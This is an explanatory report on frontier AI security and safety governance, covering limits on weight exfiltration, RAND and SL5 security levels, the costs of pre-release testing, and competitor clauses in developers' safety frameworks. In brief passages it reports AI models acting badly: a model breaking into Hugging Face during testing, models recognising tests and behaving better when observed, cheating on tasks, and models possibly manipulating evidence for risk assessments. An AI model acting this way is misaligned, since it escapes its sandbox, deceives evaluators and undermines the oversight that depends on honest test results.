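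copying time = 8S ÷ r

A limit on outbound data gives defenders time to notice a theft and cut the connection. Transferring one terabyte takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but a little over nine days at 10 megabits per second.

Anthropic made limits on how fast data can leave its systems a central part of its ASL-3 security. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* says the company hopes to lower these limits until even a thief who had broken into much of the system would struggle to finish copying the weights before someone noticed. The work also made other intrusions easier to detect, because engineers had to find out what data was leaving the systems and why.

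Nine days is optimistic, because a thief may not need the whole file. RAND warns that models work reasonably well with only 4 bits per weight, and that part of a model, perhaps a quarter, might be enough to be dangerous. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, taking a quarter of the weights at 4 bits each cuts the terabyte to about 63 gigabytes and the nine days to 14 hours. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its full size.

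RAND's example limits a server's output to 400 kilobytes an hour, which is much stricter than 10 megabits per second. At that rate, releasing a terabyte would take about 285 years. RAND also suggests allowing each approved researcher one gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in all. A single researcher would then need 83 years to copy a terabyte, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need only 20 months, or two months to copy a useful tenth of it. Individual allowances therefore also need a cap on total output.

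Such caps on outbound data are much harder to apply to a popular product. A service that produced a trillion tokens a day (an invented figure) would send out about four terabytes of text daily, more than the size of the weights, so the developer has to monitor the traffic to make sure that only text gets out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) relies on outbound limits only where the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and calls for other controls where it is not. It is a draft standard from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI companies, government and data centre operators. If small models become dangerous, outbound limits will lose much of their value.

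Slowing the theft also helps only if someone is watching and willing to act. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* says that monitoring tools that work in ordinary companies may not cope with the volume of data in an AI data centre. Stopping a large training run to investigate an alarm wastes expensive computing time, so staff have a reason to hesitate. RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on outbound data. Some thought they were extremely useful and barely disruptive, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate work.

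### What the controls cost researchers

At SL3, nobody can simply open the weights as a file. RAND suggests letting researchers run or train the model through a vetted interface that never shows them the weights. They could also run their own code on a protected server that returns very little data, or work freely in a room with an isolated network, leaving phones and storage devices outside. The isolated room suits the widest range of research, but it costs more and is hard to extend to many people.

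Many existing tools don't work under any of these arrangements because they need full access to the weights. These include popular software for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. Security can therefore slow down safety research as well as other work.

RAND would also allow access to at most 100 people for the server with capped output, 50 for the isolated room and 20 for making copies. Some of its experts wanted only a few dozen people to have any access, while others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or impossible. Two people would have to approve changes to sensitive code, and any sensitive action would first need a security review, possibly with a long wait.

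If 500 researchers each lose 15 minutes a day to approvals and repeated logins (again, invented figures), the company loses 125 hours of work daily, about what 16 full-time researchers provide. It may lose more from experiments that nobody tries because getting permission takes too long, a loss that doesn't show up in timesheets.

Thiergart and colleagues go much further for SL5. They would keep the most sensitive weights in "weight enclaves", sealed networks that each occupy a single building. Code would have to be tested and cryptographically signed before it could run there. Data that exceeded the outbound limit would leave on encrypted disks. Training one model across several sites might become impossible or require a very different method, such as carrying updates between buildings once a day.

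Their plan could also make monitoring harder. To save outbound capacity, they suggest removing a model's reasoning from its answers before the answers leave the enclave. A monitor that reads the chain of thought would then have to run inside the enclave too, under the same strict rules.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 effort

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 lists ten notable security controls for models under ASL-3. Besides limiting outbound data, the company requires a second employee to approve access to the weights, runs only pre-approved software on staff devices, and makes people with privileged cloud access log in again every hour. It also rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, so a stolen password is of little use elsewhere.

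Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard aims to stop most criminals, activists and corporate spies. It does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, or "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. The standard covered these insiders until May 2025. ASL-3 is therefore weaker in one important respect than RAND's similarly named SL3, which should also stop insiders.

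In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) credits the old policy with pushing Anthropic to build up its security staff and systems faster, which he considers clearly good. He is less sure about the heavy focus on model weights and outbound limits, though he thinks the limits were a reasonable bet.

Staff also disagreed about whom ASL-3 should stop. Some believed it should stop even a skilled employee with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it only had to stop everyone except such insiders. He thinks Anthropic probably meets this easier standard even without limits on outbound data. If he is right, those limits, the company's most prominent security project, were not needed for the standard they were meant to help meet.

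He worries that the project drew effort away from the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect against all sorts of attack. An incident that came to light in April 2026 illustrates the problem. The Next Web reported that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. Outside their assigned work, they used Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. Mythos Preview was exposed for about two weeks, without classifiers to block biological requests. The contractors took no weights, so outbound limits would not have stopped them.

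The know-how behind a model is also worth stealing. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, some of it can leak in a short conversation or from a glimpse of a screen. A state with enough chips could use it to train a similar model without copying any files.

Karnofsky led the writing of the policy that replaced these requirements, so he has a reason to describe them as flawed. But he also takes responsibility for having stressed weight security, and his account is unflattering to the company. His worry that the money and effort would have done more good elsewhere is an informed opinion, and no outsider has published a comparable assessment.

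### Which levels the companies promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required protection against theft by states for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. It described the company's safeguards in general as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". By *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), Anthropic had changed the requirement for protection against states into a recommendation for the industry.

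| What the model can do | Anthropic's requirement in May 2025 | Anthropic's own plan in April 2026 | Its advice to the industry in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known weapons | ASL-3 | Keep or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Greatly help expert teams with weapons | ASL-4 expected, details to follow | At least ASL-3, covering more uses | Roughly SL4 |
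| Dramatically speed up AI research | At least ASL-4, to stop theft by states | Ambitious security research and central logging of AI development | Roughly SL4 |

In November 2026, less than nine months after dropping the requirement in the last row, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for speeding up AI research. The definitions differ a little between versions, but under the 2025 policy such a finding would have required the company to protect its weights from states. Under the newer policy, it must instead complete what it calls "moonshot R&D for security", research into unconventional ways of stopping the best-resourced attackers, which it can do without reaching SL4.

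SL4 may also be too low. It should stop most routine state operations, but not the few that a leading state treats as a top priority. Thiergart and colleagues list a company close to fully automating AI research as a primary use case for SL5. If they are right, even the SL4 security that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry is one level too low for that company's models.

Google DeepMind has promised less security. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reports that in 2025 the company planned only security level 2 (SL2) for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 would not stop a criminal syndicate or a dishonest employee. Google's September 2026 update raised the requirement for three types of dangerous capability to what Rijo described as level 2+.

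Nevo, who also worked on RAND's security levels, found no commitment by OpenAI in 2025 to any concrete security measure, benchmark or process, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. OpenAI has since responded to a break-in by tightening security in its research clusters at considerable cost, but outsiders can't hold the company to those practices as they could to a published security level.

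Nevo does not compare Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or xAI. Developers that publish their weights, as many Chinese companies do, save the cost of protecting them but give up any safeguard that depends on controlling them.

### The price of SL4 and SL5

Neither RAND nor the SL5 Task Force puts a total price on SL4 or SL5. The nearest figure is Nevo's estimate that full-scale SL5 facilities would require "tens of billions" of dollars. He proposes that the US government own them and run them jointly with companies. His estimate is for building the facilities, so the extra cost of security alone should be lower. The estimate also leaves out slower research and lost sales.

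Karnofsky sees no plausible way to resist state-backed theft of model weights within about two years except by pausing AI development, possibly for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect is similar. For example, a company might offer its models only in very limited settings. He chose two years because Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the thresholds requiring such protection by then.

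The Task Force's design supports his point. The SL5 network has no outside connection or public-facing part, so a company could use the model for its own research but could not sell online access to it in the usual way. Thiergart and colleagues expect this restriction to become easier to accept as more of a model's value comes from research inside the company. Giving up those sales would still be an enormous sacrifice for a developer that depends on subscriptions and business customers.

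Weights are also harder to protect when several companies hold copies. Anthropic served Claude Opus 4.6 directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to its February Risk Report. A thief can target the least protected copy, so Anthropic's own security is not enough if a partner's is weaker.

The Task Force hopes that by 2028 or 2029 it will have made it possible for companies to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 highly skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. The timetable is ambitious because some necessary parts do not exist yet. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the computer's main processor to keep their memory isolated, and commercial chip security does not cover physical attacks. New security features take years to design. Private background checks may not be good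 enough to catch spies, and nobody knows how to reliably detect sophisticated attacks hidden in training data.

Delaying security will probably make it more expensive. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy research group IAPS, warns that data centres now being built are not on track to resist advanced state attackers, and that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. The US standards agency NIST has begun work on a common approach, releasing a first draft of recommendations for AI data centres in the summer, according to the law firm note *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

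### Is it acceptable to build models that states can steal?

Some critics draw a much harsher conclusion than Karnofsky does. They argue that a company that trains a model it cannot keep from a hostile state may also be supplying that state. The company then cannot justify building the model as a way to stay ahead of that state, and should stop until it can protect its models.

One commenter on Karnofsky's post reports having long told Anthropic employees that the company could not stop state-backed hackers, and says they replied that it was on track to do so and would pause if it failed. The commenter thinks this confidence misled people well beyond Anthropic, including some who supported a race with China because they assumed American companies would keep their weights safe. Those people might have chosen differently, the commenter argues, had they known that China could take the weights.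 The commenter believes a time will come for one company to pause alone, and suspects the best moment has already passed.

Karnofsky agrees about the security problem but argues that a developer pausing alone would probably not make the world safer under present conditions. He expects less careful rivals to treat a pause as an opportunity and policymakers to see it as a false alarm. Another commenter adds that moving the weights to servers secure against state attackers would halt frontier training for months or years. Neither argument shows that it is safe to continue, and Karnofsky's depends on how rivals and governments would react.

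The harm from weak security also depends on what the model can do. A state that can steal weights usually has weapons scientists already, so it gains little from a model whose main danger is that it helps novices, unless the state passes the model on. But a model that speeds up AI research could help the thief build successors to it, and the original developer would have no control over their safeguards.

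## What does it cost to test a model before release?

Most of the cost of testing is skilled people's time. This cost rises as models improve, because a test that was hard for last year's models may be too easy for this year's. A standard set of automated tests takes a week or two, but a trial of whether a model helps beginners in a laboratory can take months, and few developers would hold back a finished product that long.

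### What the tests consume

Automated capability tests give a model a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a computer scores the results. Multiple-choice tests are the cheapest kind, but they quickly become too easy. Epoch AI found that models had approached perfect scores on most published multiple-choice biology tests, after mostly scoring below human experts in early 2023. Once every new model gets nearly everything right, a developer can no longer use the test to rule out danger or measure how much a model has improved.

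Tests made of longer tasks stay useful for longer as models improve, but they need more staff. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR runs its best-known tests, which consist mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. Staff connect the model to tools, try it on a small practice set, then run it six times on each task in a larger set. The 1,000 or so runs take about a day in theory, but an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks, some tasks need repairs, and several people check whether the model got its score by cheating. Connecting unreleased models securely takes extra work. Developers also have to isolate the tests from the outside world, which OpenAI failed to do when its model broke into Hugging Face.

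Computing power can be a large expense too. The Decoder reports that METR let six models spend up to $10,000 each on a single task, which was to speed up the training of a small language model. With the same limit on every task, one attempt at each of 100 tasks could cost $1 million per model.

Expert red-teaming requires people who are harder to find. Testers spent about 1,736 hours attacking Anthropic's newer classifiers, which would cost about $260,000 at an illustrative rate of $150 an hour. Testers have to repeat part of that work whenever the model or its safeguards change.

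An alignment assessment examines whether a model deceives people, cheats or works against its operators. Staff run tests and study how the company trained the model and how the model behaves in daily use. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the section on misalignment runs to more than 60 pages. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual, and repeating the test would not fix that.

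Outside evaluations take up staff time on both sides. The evaluator has to learn how the company works, and the developer has to prepare documents, answer questions and check the draft report for secrets.

### Two biology trials

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people by comparing a group that uses it with a group that works without it. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one that Anthropic ran for biological weapons. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric, and the participants with Claude did better.

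This kind of trial is affordable. Two groups of ten people working for up to two eight-hour days would work at most 320 hours. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, that would cost up to $32,000, plus the cost of grading. Even so, in July 2025 the institute listed no human uplift trials for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI.

A written plan is only part of making a weapon, though, and for an untrained person practical skill is often a bigger obstacle than knowledge. The research group Active Site tested that skill in a real laboratory. In its study, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to work on tasks that together stood in for the process of making a virus from scratch. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use mid-2025 models from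 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The models made no clear difference to the main result. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 5.2% of the AI group (about four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group (about five). If AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about three times in four (P = 0.759). But the AI group did better on 16 of 17 more detailed measures, so the trial does not show that the models were useless.

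Active Site's trial of 153 people, which it calls the largest of its kind, was too small to settle whether AI helps novices, because so few people in either group finished. Suppose 5% of novices succeed without AI and a model doubles that to 10%. The usual statistical formula gives about 430 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or 860 in all, more than five times as many as Active Site recruited. If each person works 20 hours a week for eight weeks at $25 an hour (invented figures), pay comes to $612,000 for 153 people and $3.4 million for 860, before the cost of laboratories, materials and supervisors.

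Cheaper tests produced much more alarming results. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), notes that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a separate trial, using only computer-based tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so some participants were not using the models' full abilities.

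A developer that relied on the computer-based results would probably overestimate how much its model helps a beginner in the laboratory, but the results of a laboratory trial would arrive too late. Active Site's trial ran from June to August 2025. By the following February, when the organiser wrote about its lessons, METR was already publishing results for newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Laboratory trials are therefore more useful for checking whether the computer-based tests can be trusted than for deciding on a particular release.

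### Why tests cost more as models improve

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model should complete half the time. It fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(a − b × log t)

Here t is the time an expert needs, a and b are numbers chosen to fit the results, and σ is the same function that turned the classifier scores into probabilities. The time horizon is the value of t at which P is 50%.

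To locate that point, testers need tasks that the model sometimes fails. Of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 set, 82 take people less than four minutes, and a model that passes nearly all of these short tasks could have a horizon of two hours or 20 hours. Only 31 tasks take eight hours or longer, up from 14 (METR, 2026). By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

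In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Someone has to find out how long the new tasks take people. If N tasks each take h hours, and k experts attempt each one at a wage of w, then:

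cost of human times = N × h × k × w

In an invented example where each of 100 tasks takes three experts 27 hours each, at $100 an hour, the experts' time costs $810,000, not including the cost of running the model. That is 8,100 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person. The table shows how these totals change with task length. The last row assumes that the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months for another year.

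| Length of each task | Expert hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour (the horizon in March 2025) | 300 | $30,000 |
| 27 hours (November 2026) | 8,100 | $810,000 |
| 272 hours (November 2027, at the same pace) | 81,600 | $8.2 million |

These figures exclude failed attempts. METR's experts average about five years of relevant experience, but some still don't finish the tasks. If a third of attempts fail and take as long as the successful ones, three successful completions of each 27-hour task would cost $1.2 million.

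Testers pay for the human times only once and can reuse them for later models. But models are mastering the tasks sooner, so each set is useful for fewer models. If a set costs $810,000, that is $81,000 per model when it lasts for ten models and $405,000 when it lasts for two. Models had already partly mastered MirrorCode, a set of long coding tasks METR made with Epoch AI, before it was finished.

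METR saves money on some tasks by using expert estimates of human completion times instead of measuring them, but the estimates are less precise. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10% however the human times are treated. The horizons are much less certain. Counting failed human attempts raises them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Rough human times are therefore good enough for measuring how fast models improve, but less helpful to a company deciding whether one model has crossed a fixed threshold.

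Longer tasks are also harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one of METR's newer tests, in which models design AI evaluations and METR's researchers judge the results. Computers can't yet do this reliably, so the researchers have to score every attempt by every model.

Testers can also measure how people perform with a model, rather than testing the model alone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This method comes closer to measuring what a company wants to know about faster AI research, without first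 timing experts on a hundred tasks. But each new model needs new participants, and one programming task may be a poor guide to research as a whole.

### How long testers get

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called the change "reckless", and some OpenAI researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as the creation of biological weapons.

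When the news site Obsolete asked about the Financial Times report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework. That is a partial answer, because OpenAI begins with automated tests under the framework, and automation can shorten testing without making it worse. But automation doesn't explain how a tester could do the slower expert work in under a week, when METR needs at least one to two weeks for a single set of automated tasks. Readers can't check the names or full evidence of the Financial Times's sources, but OpenAI's reply to Obsolete did not dispute the shorter times.

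For 2026, there is more evidence about what outside evaluators could see than about how many days they had. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August Risk Report show how much access can vary even between two parts of one document. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing. It has since announced broader access for independent evaluators, some of whom will be embedded in the company.

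METR saw far more when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explaining that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check most of the reasons for them. Commercial secrecy therefore makes deep access less useful to the public, as well as riskier for developers to grant.

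Both reviews came out months after the models were in use, so neither could have delayed a release. Evaluators are also short of staff, which would limit the benefit of giving them more time. METR says its limited capacity prevents it from testing every notable model, and in mid-2026 it still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

### How often developers have to test

Anthropic now schedules its main assessment by date instead of by individual releases or accumulated improvements. Under version 3.4, it has three separate publishing duties.

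| What triggers it | What Anthropic must publish | When |
|---|---|---|
| The calendar | A Risk Report on all public models and the riskiest internal ones | Every three to six months |
| Public release of a significantly more capable model | An analysis of that model's risks | With the release |
| An internal model that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | An analysis of that model's risks | Within 30 days of Anthropic's finding |

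Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon covers a single model. Under Anthropic's approach, one report can assess many similar models together, so a company that releases many of them saves the most that way. OpenAI plans to make its safety arguments earlier, before each major training run. This would cause more delay, but it is the only one of the three approaches that can stop a dangerous model from being built.

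Periodic reports leave gaps between them. The August report covered the situation on July 15, when Anthropic was already using an unreleased system called Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than its best public one. The Next Web reports that Model 2 had not been through all the tests Anthropic runs before a release. The 30-day period for internal models also starts only when Anthropic concludes that the risk is significantly greater, so a slow or mistaken judgement postpones the deadline.

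Delays matter more when models improve quickly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on November 5, almost four months after the date Anthropic's report describes. At the current pace, time horizons would have doubled by then, and would roughly triple between two reports six months apart. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had concluded that its research had not yet doubled in speed. Its clearest tests could not settle the question because they no longer detected improvements.

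Regular reports can also repeat an oversight. In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons as very low, but it had not considered the contractors' platforms, where the biological classifiers were off. In August it revised the February rating to low. More frequent reports might not have caught the problem sooner, since nobody was checking those platforms.

Automation saves the most time on work that a computer can check, such as running thousands of coding tasks or searching transcripts for cheating. It is much weaker at deciding what to test. In METR's November study, staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Under Anthropic's policy, once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, reviewers should also consider that the models may have manipulated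 the evidence.

Anthropic has tried automating part of the review. It gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to look for errors and omissions in the August report's section on misalignment. The model took 24 minutes to do a job that could take a person weeks. According to The Next Web, the model wrote that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports" and that Anthropic had removed an important incident it could have described in general terms. Anthropic published the report anyway. It called the criticisms fair and said that some would have been worth addressing in greater detail with more time.

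## What do the frameworks say about cost and competitors?

OpenAI says it may relax a safeguard if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. Google DeepMind has warned that it may not follow parts of its framework unless other developers adopt similar rules, and Meta limits one of its strictest security promises to what is "commercially practicable". Anthropic has changed its position the most. Until February 2026, it promised not to train or release a model it could not make acceptably safe. It now commits to delaying a model only in certain competitive situations, though it says it would consider a pause in others.

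### Limits based on cost

In the framework it published in February 2025, Meta promises to stop developing any model that would uniquely enable one of the catastrophes it lists, and to limit access to a small number of experts. It also promises to protect the model from hacking and theft, but only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. Meta does not define "commercially practicable". The phrase could excuse it only from measures that would ruin the company, or from any that would make the model unprofitable. Outsiders therefore can't tell when Meta has broken this promise.

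OpenAI takes disruption into account in a different way. Its Safety Advisory Group tries to recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. The difference is easier to see if we write the two promises as optimisation problems:

OpenAI: minimise disruption, subject to risk ≤ acceptable level

Meta: minimise risk, subject to cost ≤ practicable level

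If adequate protection is cheap, both rules lead to the same result. If it is very expensive, OpenAI has to pay for it or hold the model back, while Meta can keep the model with weaker protection.

The difference may be smaller in practice, because OpenAI's executives make the final decision. They can accept any remaining risk and act without waiting for the advisory group, although the board can reverse their decisions. Cost can influence these decisions even if no clause mentions it.

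OpenAI also has more limited exceptions. It uses outside evaluators "when available and feasible". In the framework it wrote to meet its legal duties, OpenAI estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable". Under the same framework, it considers it unnecessary to update a model's safety report if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This avoids duplicate work, but the old report may be out of date until the new model is released.

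Anthropic includes cost in the definition of a threshold. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic counts AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. If the human team cost $1 billion a year (an invented figure), models that could do the same work for up to about $5 billion a year would cross the threshold. Including cost is reasonable, since automation that costs too much to use won't speed up research. But the price of running a model tends to fall, so a model could cross the threshold months after its release without becoming more capable.

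xAI took another approach in its August 2025 framework, which sets pass marks on specific tests. For example, a model should answer fewer than one in 20 of a set of restricted questions about weapons and similar dangers. A pass mark does not move with a rival's behaviour or with the cost of meeting it, but xAI chooses both the test and the mark.

### When a rival's model counts

OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025. It applies when another developer has a model with "High" or "Critical" capability, OpenAI's two danger levels, and does not protect it as well as OpenAI would. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, but it must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, with evidence that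 they are.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. The clause's conditions are stricter than a brief summary suggests, but the promise to keep safeguards more protective than the rival's adds little restraint. If OpenAI blocked 99% of dangerous requests and the rival blocked 20%, OpenAI could drop to 25% and still keep that promise. Nearly all the restraint must come from the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself.

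The clause on lowering safeguards is also broader in the full framework than in OpenAI's public summary. In the summary, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the clause applies when a rival "releases" a high-risk system, but in the framework itself it applies when a rival might "develop or release" one. An unreleased model gives ordinary attackers nothing to use, so it is a much weaker reason for lowering safeguards, and OpenAI would struggle to confirm what a rival was doing with it.

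OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Weak safeguards at those companies could therefore make OpenAI's planned safeguards look sufficient, without OpenAI invoking the clause or having to announce anything. The 2021 baseline doesn't prevent this, because OpenAI uses it to decide whether a model is dangerous, not whether its safeguards are adequate.

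Google DeepMind's wording in February 2025 was looser. The company described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, saying they do much less good if only some developers use them. Whether it adopted the framework's protocols itself might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to announce such a decision or to stay more protective than its rivals. But Google DeepMind (2025) also says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a threshold, so it does not always wait for other developers to act.

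The newer framework that OpenAI wrote to comply with the law has no competitor clause, so its limit on the remaining risk applies whatever other companies do.

### Marginal risk

All these clauses rely on marginal risk. A safeguard does less good if an attacker can get the same help from another company. Suppose 100 people want an AI model's help with a serious attack, and companies A and B offer equally useful models. The table shows how many of them get help.

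| | B has a safeguard | B has none |
|---|---|---|
| A has a safeguard | 5 | 90 |
| A has none | 90 | 100 |

A's safeguard stops 85 people if B also has one. If B has none, most of the people A turns away go to B, so A's safeguard stops only ten, and A is right that dropping it would add little to the total.

B can make the same calculation about A. If both drop their safeguards, each can truthfully say that it is responsible for only ten extra cases, even though 95 more people get help than if both had kept the safeguards. Each company treats the other's behaviour as fixed, so neither counts the harm they cause together.

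The argument is also weaker when the models are not equally useful. If A's model is much better than B's, fewer attackers can get what they need by switching to B, so A's safeguard prevents more harm. Developers with the best models should therefore be the most cautious about using marginal risk as a reason to relax their safeguards.

### From "extreme emergency" to version 3.0

In its first policy, in September 2023, Anthropic said it could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a case where a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely to follow soon, and where AI would help with the defence. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would make its reasons public as far as it could.

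In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this with a footnote that covered a much more ordinary situation and no longer required it to consult a government before acting. Anthropic might now lower its own requirements if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding little to the risk. If it lowered its requirements, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and make the case for regulation to the US government.

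In May 2025, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This main promise was still strict, because keeping it would require the company to pause if it could not build the safeguards in time.

Anthropic removed that implied commitment in February 2026 with version 3.0. In explaining the change, it wrote that it had put its ASL-3 protections in place "at reasonable costs", but gave no figure. It added that higher levels, such as RAND's SL5, might be impossible for one company to reach alone. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act. But it could not make a strong case from its biology tests that the risk was either low or high, and the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

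Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the policy's purpose. Instead, it separated what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Readers can now see the gap between the two, which diluted requirements would have hidden.

Anthropic's account of its old policy is less accurate. It now says that the previous version promised to reduce risk to acceptable levels "without regard to" whether other developers did the same. But the 2024 footnote allowed it to take other developers into account. Anthropic could already have lowered its safeguards in response to a reckless rival, so wanting that flexibility cannot fully explain the rewrite. The larger change was that Anthropic stopped promising in advance to halt if it fell short.

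### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic's remaining commitments about competitors are in Appendix A of its policy. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay development and release until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
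| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at comparable or lower cost or effort | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic must delay only while it is ahead of its competitors. If it is four months ahead and needs ten months to make a model safe, its duty to delay ends after about four months, when competitors catch up. They may have equally dangerous models by then, and Anthropic can continue before the safety work is finished.

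One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from its commitment to match careful competitors. Suppose four other companies are close to building a highly capable model, and each has a 70% chance of being able to make a strong safety argument. If these chances are independent, the probability that all four can do so is 0.7⁴, or about 24%.

Neither commitment covers the common situation in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards, so Appendix A does not require any delay then. This is probably the current situation. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its automated research threshold, but it could hardly claim clear evidence that neither OpenAI nor Google would soon do the same, or strong evidence that every competitor was safe.

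The duty to match a better safeguard applies more widely, because it covers any model and a single competitor's safeguard can trigger it. OpenAI's near-complete monitoring of its internal coding agents is a plausible example, since in July Anthropic was checking only a small sample of much of its own traffic. But the duty applies only if the costs are comparable. If a safeguard costs OpenAI $50 million and would cost Anthropic $60 million, the costs are arguably comparable. If it would cost Anthropic $200 million, they are not, and the duty does not apply even if the safeguard would be well worth the money. Anthropic would also need to know what OpenAI spent, and companies rarely publish that.

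OpenAI and Anthropic handle missing information about competitors in opposite ways. OpenAI must confirm that a rival is careless before it can lower its safeguards, so they stay in place if it can't find out. Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. The choice of default matters a great deal because companies keep most of their safety work private.

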